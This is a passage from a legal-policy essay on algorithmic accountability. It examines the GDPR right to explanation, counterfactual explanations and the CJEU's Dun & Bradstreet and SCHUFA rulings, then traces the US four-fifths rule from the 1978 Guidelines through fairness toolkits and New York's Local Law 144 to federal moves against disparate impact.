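The phrase "right to explanation" spread anyway. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a compliance guide for people who build AI systems, describes the right as "written into" the GDPR and quotes Recital 71 as the text of that right, though it adds that lawyers dispute what the recital requires. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) lists the data protection authorities' non-binding guidelines alongside Articles 15 and 22 in a table of "E.U. legal text". *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) is more careful and traces the first major debate about explaining algorithmic decisions to the "presumption" of a right in the GDPR. Papers like these are good evidence of what researchers believed the law required, but much weaker evidence of what banks sent to customers.

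### What explanation research produced meanwhile

While the lawyers argued, computer scientists built tools for explaining individual predictions. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model responds to them, and fits a simple model to those responses. The simple model shows which inputs mattered near that case. SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Both can work on a model whose internal workings people can't interpret.

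LIME and SHAP can also give wrong explanations, which matters in law. LIME explains a decision using a simpler model that only approximates the one that made it. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could build a classifier that discriminated by race while LIME and SHAP attributed its decisions to harmless features. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. Cynthia Rudin had argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

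A third approach came from two people on the lawyers' side of the debate. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt joined the computer scientist Chris Russell to propose telling people what would have changed a decision. Someone refused a loan, for example, might be told that they would have got it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. These counterfactual explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell said that the GDPR did not require such explanations, and offered them as a way for companies to do more than the law demanded without revealing how their models work.

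The method is a search for the smallest change that gives the result the person wanted. If *x* is the applicant's data, *x′* the altered data, *f* the model and *y′* the desired output, the program looks for the *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises an output that falls short of the desired one, and the program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's usual spread in the population (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results, so that a change of one year doesn't count the same as a change of one euro. Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, included a search for counterfactuals, but it looks for the most similar real example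 with a different result.

### What the authorities put in their guidelines

The EU's national data protection authorities, working together as the Article 29 Working Party, published draft guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and a final version in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board replaced the working party that May and endorsed the guidelines.

The authorities agreed with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that Article 15 is about the consequences of the processing and doesn't require an explanation of a particular decision. But they also wanted companies to tell people which factors a system takes into account and how much weight each has "on an aggregate level", so that people could challenge a decision. That is close to the account of inputs that Goodman and Flaxman had asked for. Companies did not have to disclose the full algorithm, but they could not use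 a system's complexity as a reason to disclose nothing. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, while some companies had preferred to read it as a right that people must invoke.

In their credit example, a lender that uses a score should explain the main characteristics behind it, where the data came from and why they are relevant, such as the application form, past arrears and public insolvency records. The example does not include telling applicants what would have changed the result. Their car insurance example loosely includes that idea. An insurer that monitors driving offers an app comparing fictional drivers, with tips on how to brake and accelerate to pay less. They also suggested "algorithmic auditing" as good practice, meaning tests that a system performs as intended and does not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified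 results. The 2022 table lists algorithmic auditing under EU legal text.

### One refused applicant and three explanations

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

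According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm isn't concise or intelligible enough. To make the explanation transparent and intelligible, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

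For example, a lender might give every applicant 200 points, add or subtract points based on three facts, and approve anyone who reaches 320.

| Fact | Points | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Effect compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +3 per €1,000 | €32,000 (96) | €40,000 (120) | −24 |
| Years at current address | +15 per year | 2 (30) | 6 (90) | −60 |
| Missed payments in two years | −60 each | 1 (−60) | 0.5 (−30) | −30 |
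| Total, with the 200 points | | 266 | 380 | −114 |

Suppose the lender sends only the formula. Since it uses just three facts, a patient applicant could check the result on paper. A real scoring model may combine hundreds of decision trees, and a file containing them would be useless to her. The Court most clearly ruled out sending such a file alone. It objected to using a formula in place of an explanation, so the lender in this example could probably comply by sending the formula with the applicant's own figures and a few plain sentences.

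Now suppose the lender sends a list of feature weights. If the list gives only the general weights of income, address and payment history, it roughly meets the 2018 guidelines but probably falls short of the judgment, because it leaves out how the lender used *her* data. The last column of the table does better, because it shows that her short stay at her address lowered her score most. It also lists a missed payment, which she can dispute if it belongs to someone else with the same name. But the column could also mislead her. It compares her with an average applicant, who has half a missed payment, so the missed payment appears to have lowered her score by only 30 points. Removing it would raise her score by 60 points and get her the loan.

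Lists of this kind may also fail to describe the lender's actual model. The effects in the last column are exact because this model is simple. For a complicated model, the lender might use a tool like LIME, and the applicant would receive a description of a simpler stand-in model. That description probably would not always count as the procedure "actually applied".

The counterfactual explanation is the most useful to her. She would have been approved without the missed payment (326 points), with an income of €50,000 (exactly 320), or with six years at her address (326). If the missed payment was recorded in error, she now knows that correcting it would change the result, and she has what she needs to contest the decision.

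Under the 2017 method, which of these the lender sends depends on how it measures distance. Suppose it divides each change by the usual spread for that item and sends the smallest result. If the spread is €12,000 for income, two years for address and one missed payment, the changes come to 1.5, 2 and 1, and she hears about the missed payment. If the spread of missed payments is a half, that change comes to 2, and the program tells her to earn €18,000 more. She would then not learn about the missed payment, which she could have disputed, or that the lender counts years at an address, which may work against recent immigrants. Solon Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan similarly argued in 2020 that whoever chooses among the possible counterfactuals has a good deal of power over what the person finds out.

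A lender that sends only a single counterfactual is taking a risk. The Court said a company could make its information transparent and intelligible by showing how different data would have changed the result, but it separately required a description of which data the company used and how. The lender would be safer explaining both how the applicant's own data affected the decision and which changes would have got her the loan. National courts still have to decide how much less would be enough.

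If a lender objects that its points are a trade secret, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the lender's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a change for credit agencies, because in 2014, under the older EU directive on data protection, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let one of them, SCHUFA, keep its formula secret, including the weights.

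### Did the Court borrow the idea?

The Court's sentence about a variation in the data sounds very much like the 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations, which was widely known by then, dealt with the same regulation and used credit as an example. Two of the paper's three purposes for explanations, understanding a decision and contesting it, also appear in the heading of the Court's press release.

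But the evidence shows only a resemblance. The press release doesn't attribute the idea to anyone, and the Court's judgments hardly ever cite academic work. A citation would most naturally appear in the opinion of the Advocate General, the independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule. Even that would show only that the adviser knew the paper, not that the judges relied on it. The idea could also have come from elsewhere. The authorities' insurance example contains some of it, and a bank clerk who tells a customer "you'd have got the loan if you earned a bit more" is giving a counterfactual explanation.

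If the Court did take the idea of counterfactuals from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, it also left out the feature that made the method attractive to companies. Their paper offered counterfactuals as a way to help people without opening the black box, but the Court requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it applied, even when they are complex.

On the older question of whether a right to explanation exists, the Court held, contrary to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, that a person may demand an explanation of how the company reached the decision about them. Its reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles, who also considered what the information is for. Here too, the Court need not have borrowed the argument. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, which they cannot do without knowing the reasons for it, so a judge could reach the same conclusion by reading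 the GDPR's articles together. The Court also compared the different language versions of "meaningful", including the French *utiles* (useful), which is an ordinary method of interpreting EU law.

The influence of the authorities' guidelines is easier to trace. In *Dun & Bradstreet* the Court cited them by page. In the earlier SCHUFA case, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe advised that a company should give people general information about the factors in a decision and their weight on an aggregate level. The authorities had written nearly the same words in 2018. So if computer scientists' ideas reached the judges, it was probably through regulators, who had already selected and softened them.

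### A reading that the Court rejected

The scoring industry read Article 22 as not applying to credit agencies, because an agency calculates a score and the bank that receives it makes the decision. On this reading, if a bank employee is also involved, nobody takes a decision based *solely* on automated processing.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had supported this reading in its 2014 ruling, saying that there was no automated decision when a score merely served as a basis for a person's final decision. The reading therefore had the court's approval and was also an industry's everyday practice, which is roughly what Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity would predict.

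The case that ended it began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what it held about her, it told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information to the companies that made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

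On 7 December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges gave weight to the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. They also pointed to a gap that the industry's reading would have left, since the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, as the authorities had said in 2018.

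Unlike many of the American judges in Edelman's research, the Court of Justice asked how the practice in front of it worked, and the answer decided the case. It helped that an applicant was willing to go to court over a score and a lower court doubted the established view enough to refer the question. Even so, the industry's reading governed lending in Germany from before the GDPR applied until the end of 2023. The new test leaves room for argument, because a bank can still say that it looks at a score without drawing *strongly* on it.

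### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. (The Digital Omnibus on AI, which changes the AI Act, is a separate law.) The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. Paragraph 1, which now begins with a person's right, would instead provide that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

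The last change matters most in practice. In 2018 the authorities wrote that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if the company has an effective and less intrusive alternative. A lender that could have asked an employee to decide therefore had trouble showing that automation was necessary. The amendment would remove the argument that an employee could have decided instead, and its recital would require only that the lender choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* systems.

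The proposal would also affect the right that the applicant used in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The Commission wanted companies to be able to charge for or refuse an Article 15 request if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might well raise that objection against someone who wants an explanation in order to sue it. The Council's February 2026 draft narrowed this ground by requiring the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), gave as one example of abuse a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". That leaves some uncertainty for applicants already in court.

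The Council, which represents the member states, at first seemed to reject the change to Article 22 altogether by leaving it out of its February draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But on 17 April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) presented a new compromise that several member states had asked for. It kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions and preserved the person's right. The Commission's point about contracts returned in a recital, which says that an automated decision can be necessary even where full automation is not the only way to take it. The May draft has the same clarification.

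Moving the point from an article to a recital is a concession on the wording of Article 22, but a recital can still strongly affect how a court reads an article, as Recital 71 did in *Dun & Bradstreet*. From the opposite side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council's approach "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more interpretive power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. A lender would want the clarification in the article, where a data protection authority could not interpret it narrowly so easily.

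Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The arguments published since then have mostly been about parts of the text other than automated decisions. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and doesn't mention automated decisions. *AI*, by noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, attacks a new article on using personal data for AI. The history of that article shows that a deletion at this stage can be reversed. The Council's presidency proposed dropping it in April, the May draft put similar wording in a recital, and by October it was an article again.

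The European Parliament's position is less certain. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal, Rijo notes. Work then paused because of divisions inside the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the main Swedish employers' federation.

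Negotiations with the Council can start only once the Parliament has its own position. So as of early December 2026, the 2016 wording of Article 22 is still the law, and credit agencies must follow it as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*.

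## Does the meaning survive translation into a metric? The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies published a ratio to help their staff decide which employers to investigate for discrimination. Computer scientists later used it to define unfairness in algorithms, and since 2023 New York City has required some employers to publish it. The ratio is nearly fifty years old, which is long enough to see what happened to the parts of the law it left out.

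### What a worker has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers more than deliberate discrimination. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These rules shut out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another and the employer can't justify it. Congress added this doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

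A worker who shows such a disparity has made a prima facie case, meaning there is enough evidence that the employer has to answer it. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, for example by showing that it predicts job performance (National Women's Law Center, *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer*, 2026). Few workers then win by proposing a less harmful alternative, according to computer scientist Raghavan and law professor Kim in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

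Even the first step, choosing a comparison group, takes legal judgment. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women in Brooklyn's fire service. A lawyer could compare their numbers with the population of Brooklyn, where they work, or of all New York City, where the fire service recruits. Some workers have lost cases because they chose too broad a comparison, and what a court accepts depends partly on the purpose of the statute.

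### The ratio and its arithmetic

After 1964 several federal agencies shared enforcement of the law and gave employers different advice about hiring tests. The main ones, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test has an "adverse impact" on a group must validate it, usually with a technical and expensive study of whether the test relates to the job. An employer whose test has no adverse impact can skip the study. How investigators recognise adverse impact therefore affects which employers have to validate their tests.

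The Guidelines set out the four-fifths rule. Investigators take the share of each racial, ethnic or sex group that the employer selected and divide it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

The 0.8 threshold has no statistical basis. Watkins and Chen trace it to California guidance from 1972 and found no official reason for it. By one participant's account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff couldn't run one, and 80% was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. The federal agencies also needed a simple test. In 1978 the EEOC's chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year and had to choose among them. The agencies wrote in a set of questions and answers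 that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the employer fails the rule. The table compares this employer with a much smaller one and a larger one. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least as large as each employer's if that employer had treated men and women alike.

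| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | Fails | 3 to 5 in 100, depending on the test |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | Certain |
| 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 | Passes | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

The small employer can't divide five places evenly between ten men and ten women, so it would fail the rule every time even if it drew names from a hat. Raghavan and Kim, who use the same numbers, note that if this employer had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. The large employer passes, although it selected 100 fewer women than men, a gap that chance almost certainly doesn't explain.

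The result also depends on how selective the employer is. In another example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with 0.81, although it rejects Black applicants almost three times as often as white ones. Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates would reverse the ranking of the two employers.

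The Guidelines themselves allowed investigators to disregard a low ratio when the numbers were small, and to act on a ratio above 0.8 when the gap was statistically and practically significant. Courts have gone further and mostly rely on significance tests. In 1988 the Supreme Court remarked that the four-fifths rule was no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and several appeals courts have refused to treat it as decisive.

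An employment test can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still face a disparate impact claim, as a dispute over drug tests in the Boston police shows. The department tested officers' hair, and nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of Black to white officers' pass rates was far above 0.8. But Black officers failed more often, and they argued that the test was unreliable for their hair. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the federal appeals court held that the gap was statistically significant and that the officers had made out a prima facie case. In 2016 it accepted that the test was job-related, but ruled that a jury could find that the department had refused a fairer alternative, following a positive hair test with urine tests.

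### From a reason to investigate to a definition

Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and three other computer scientists brought the rule into machine learning in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). They wanted to know whether someone could detect the risk of disparate impact from a dataset alone, without seeing the algorithm that would use it. Their test is whether the other columns can be used to predict the protected trait, such as sex. If a program can tell the women from the men using those columns, a hiring algorithm could treat them differently without using a column marked "sex". They also proposed a repair, which gives people the same value if they hold the same rank within their own group. A woman who scores higher than 90% of women and a man who scores higher than 90% of men would get the same score.

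This work needed a definition, and Feldman and colleagues used the 80% figure. A dataset has disparate impact, in their terms, if

Pr(selected | minority group) ÷ Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

They knew that this simplified the law, and noted that the Supreme Court had resisted any rigid formula. The simplification is easy to defend in a research paper, because nobody can prove a theorem about "business necessity". But it changed the rule in several ways, which Watkins and Chen list. Under the Guidelines, certain agencies will generally regard a low ratio as evidence, whereas the metric defines a low ratio as disparate impact. The Guidelines cover only employment, but the metric covers any yes-or-no decision about people, and it allows for only two groups.

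The metric also compares each minority with the majority, while the Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose most applicants are white, and an employer selects 70% of white applicants, 90% of Asian applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Under the Guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67, which is below four-fifths and would draw an investigator's attention. Under the metric, it is 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86, so the employer passes.

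Programmers then built the metric into fairness toolkits, software packages that measure how a model treats different groups. Watkins and Chen, who published an earlier version of their study with Michael McKenna in 2022, looked at seven toolkits. The table lists the four free ones, with downloads as of February 2022.

| Toolkit | Downloads | Its name for the ratio | Suggests an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
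| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 392,000 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 179,000 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 84,000 | Impact parity | Yes |
| audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,000 | 4/5 test | Yes |

The three commercial products, from Salesforce, Fairplay AI and H2O.ai, also used the threshold. Aequitas applied it to other measures too, such as false positive rates, and told users that a model between 0.8 and 1.25 would pass the audit. In its documentation for audit-AI, the hiring-software company pymetrics called the ratio a "legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and recommended it outside employment too. Fairplay AI sold its version to mortgage lenders, although the federal fair-lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule.

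Watkins and Chen conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and ask computer scientists to stop using the legal term for the metric. Microsoft's developers had already left both the name and the threshold out of Fairlearn, but one data scientist who found no threshold there used the one in IBM's toolkit instead.

There is good evidence of what developers told their users, but weaker evidence of what the users did. Download counts include automated installations, and nobody knows how many people relied on a passing score as legal advice. Still, the evidence supports the concern of Selbst and colleagues about formal definitions. Feldman and colleagues included a caveat about the Supreme Court in their paper, but the instructions for software packages that adopted the metric often left it out.

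### A test for past hiring as a target for training

An investigator computes the ratio from decisions an employer has already made. Raghavan and Kim explain how this differs from what a developer does when building the ratio into a model. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the data. The developer adds the condition that the ratio of selection rates must be at least four-fifths, and the program looks for the most accurate model that meets it.

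The employer that selected 60 men and 45 women needs 48 women to reach a ratio of 0.8, so the program searches for the change that adds three women with the smallest loss of measured accuracy. The original model may have marked people down for a gap in their employment, which would affect more women and might have nothing to do with the job. A psychologist who designed a hiring test in the traditional way would also compute the ratio, but would then ask why women were selected at a lower rate and whether to drop the question that caused it, whereas the program can reach 0.8 without anyone looking into the cause.

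The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model chooses the right people. A developer could rank the men carefully and pick the best 60, then pick 48 women at random and still satisfy the rule. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues warned that an employer could even deliberately select weak candidates from one group and later cite their poor performance as a reason not to hire from it.

Commercial developers mostly work by trial and error. They build a model, test it for gaps between groups, remove the data that contribute to the gaps, and repeat this until the model passes. Raghavan and Kim accept that this may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but they note that it also protects the employer from being sued. Without a disparity, a worker can't make out a prima facie case and the employer doesn't have to validate its test. In 1978, the agencies used the ratio to decide which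 employers to ask whether a test measured anything relevant to the job, but a vendor can avoid that question by training its model to pass.

This can help applicants. Title VII is meant to remove pointless barriers, and three more women in the example get through. But an outsider who sees a ratio of 0.8 can't tell whether the developer removed a barrier or merely adjusted the result.

### In defence of a crude number

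Anyone with the same four counts will compute the same ratio, without needing access to the model. This was the reason for the rule in 1972, and it still applies to a journalist, a union or a small city agency. Just Security's test for a good rule was whether a regulator can judge a company against a standard the company didn't choose, and the four-fifths rule easily passes.

The more sophisticated alternatives also have faults. A significance test can miss real discrimination at a small employer because the numbers are too low, and at a very large employer it will pick up tiny differences that nobody would take to court. Raghavan and Kim note that courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and its significance, with no fixed rule for combining them. A judge with months to spend on a case can work this way, but an official screening thousands of employers needs something quicker.

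A fixed threshold also gives an auditor something definite to check. In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics, which the company had paid for, examining whether its software enforced the four-fifths rule as promised. They could check this by inspecting the code, which they couldn't have done for a promise to be "fair". But the audit could confirm only that the company kept its promise, and a model can meet the threshold without being any good at predicting who will do the job well.

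So the defence holds when the ratio is used as a warning sign, but it is weaker when the developers under inspection have trained their systems to meet the ratio. Raghavan and Kim propose that developers combine several measures and use information that only developers have, such as how people in the training data actually performed. This would reveal more than the ratio does but would be harder for outsiders to check.

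The ratio also needs a yes-or-no outcome, which much of the newer hiring software doesn't produce. A program that extracts skills from a CV, or writes a paragraph about a candidate for a recruiter, may favour one group in ways that never show up as a difference in selection rates.

### New York City puts the ratio into law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

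The City Council defined a covered tool as software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. That phrase could cover almost any software a recruiter looks at. In its final rule of April 2023, the department limited it to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

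This is much narrower than the everyday sense of "substantially assist". An employer that gives an AI score a weight of 30%, an interview 35% and a written test 35% is outside the law, even if most candidates with a low score would be rejected. The employer also sets the weights, and nobody outside can see them. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem with credit scores and looked at what banks did when a score was low. In New York, an employer can avoid the law by describing its process in the right way.

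For tools inside the definition, the auditor has to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city used the Guidelines' formula, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, whereas Feldman and colleagues divide by the majority group's rate. So the ratio probably came into New York law directly from the 1978 Guidelines, though the toolkits may have made it more familiar. The department set no pass mark, and the auditor doesn't have to ask whether the tool predicts job performance or whether a fairer one exists. The law thus requires only the calculation used in the first step of a disparate impact claim.

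If a tool scores candidates but doesn't select them, the auditor computes the share of each group that scores above the median and compares those shares. This can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

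In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers as a job applicant would. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice telling candidates about the tool. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer that had decided its tool wasn't covered had nothing to post. They called this "null compliance".

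Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The city doesn't require that figure, but employers have long known it from the Guidelines, and an employer with a lower ratio can avoid publishing it by deciding that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues think this discretion may explain the pattern. It could also be that the tools are good or that vendors train their models to pass, and the audits alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If employers do withhold low ratios, 0.8 has in practice become a requirement for publication.

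The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department relied on complaints and had received two in the first two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, it failed to route three-quarters of them correctly. The department had checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The gap suggests that the department did not have a settled view of what counted as a violation, which is unsurprising because the main question is how an employer privately weighs its criteria.

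### The federal government abandons disparate impact

The federal government now opposes the law that the ratio was meant to serve. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing rules against practices that are discriminatory only in their effects (Insurance Journal, *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers will hire by race to avoid liability for unequal results.

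The opinion also changes what each side would have to show. As the Justice Department summarises it, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. So in every case the worker would have to win the final step, showing an alternative, where few succeed now. The Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines' process for validating a test "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

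Former equal-employment officials replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the ban on deliberate discrimination alongside the disparate impact rules. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that they also objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing protections against AI tools that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. She holds that the question for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

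The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about hiring by race applies more strongly to the four-fifths rule as a training target than as an investigator's rule of thumb. A developer who tunes a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 has used data on race or sex to decide which model will choose people, while an investigator who computes the ratio doesn't change who gets a job. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers already hesitate to give a model race as an input because that may itself be discrimination. Now a federal investigator could see a ratio that looks reassuring in a New York audit and ask how the vendor achieved it. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's current chair, has said that an employer is in "unlawful territory" if demographic data even partly motivate a decision. She was talking about workforce statistics, and it isn't clear how she would apply this to a model.

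The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and it is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, according to a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. State agencies can also enforce their own laws. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that employers faced a harder decision about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparities.

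Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was dropping its disparate impact rule, and the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, effective 31 July. The law firm NT Lakis expects this to have little practical effect on private employers.

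The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. The agency has separately proposed ending the requirement to keep the records needed to calculate the ratio. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that on 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual figures on the race and sex of large companies' workers, which its investigators had used since 1966 to spot patterns worth pursuing.

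The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that rescinding the Guidelines would leave employers open to the same lawsuits but remove the official method of validating a test, which has worked as a safe harbour. It advises them to keep analysing their hiring data, but through their lawyers, so that the results stay confidential.

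## Does guidance without legal force still govern conduct? US agencies

The planned repeal of the Uniform Guidelines will show whether employers keep computing a ratio that federal investigators no longer use. Banking and consumer lending provide earlier cases, because federal agencies there have already withdrawn or softened guidance that firms had followed for years.

### Why firms follow texts that do not bind them

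A US agency that wants to create a binding duty normally has to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments from the public and respond to them, which can take years. It can issue guidance without these steps, but guidance has no legal force. If the agency takes a firm to court, it has to prove that the firm broke a statute or a regulation.

Critics have long complained that guidance binds in practice anyway. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on his interviews with 135 people in government, industry and elsewhere. He found that the pressure on firms is often real, but comes mostly from their situation and seldom from officials trying to avoid the formal procedure. A firm that needs an agency's approval has little to gain from arguing, and a firm that the same officials inspect every year wants their trust. Compliance staff tend to favour the cautious course,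 and where penalties are severe, firms don't want to be the test case. Officials also stick to guidance because exceptions take time to consider and other firms complain about them.

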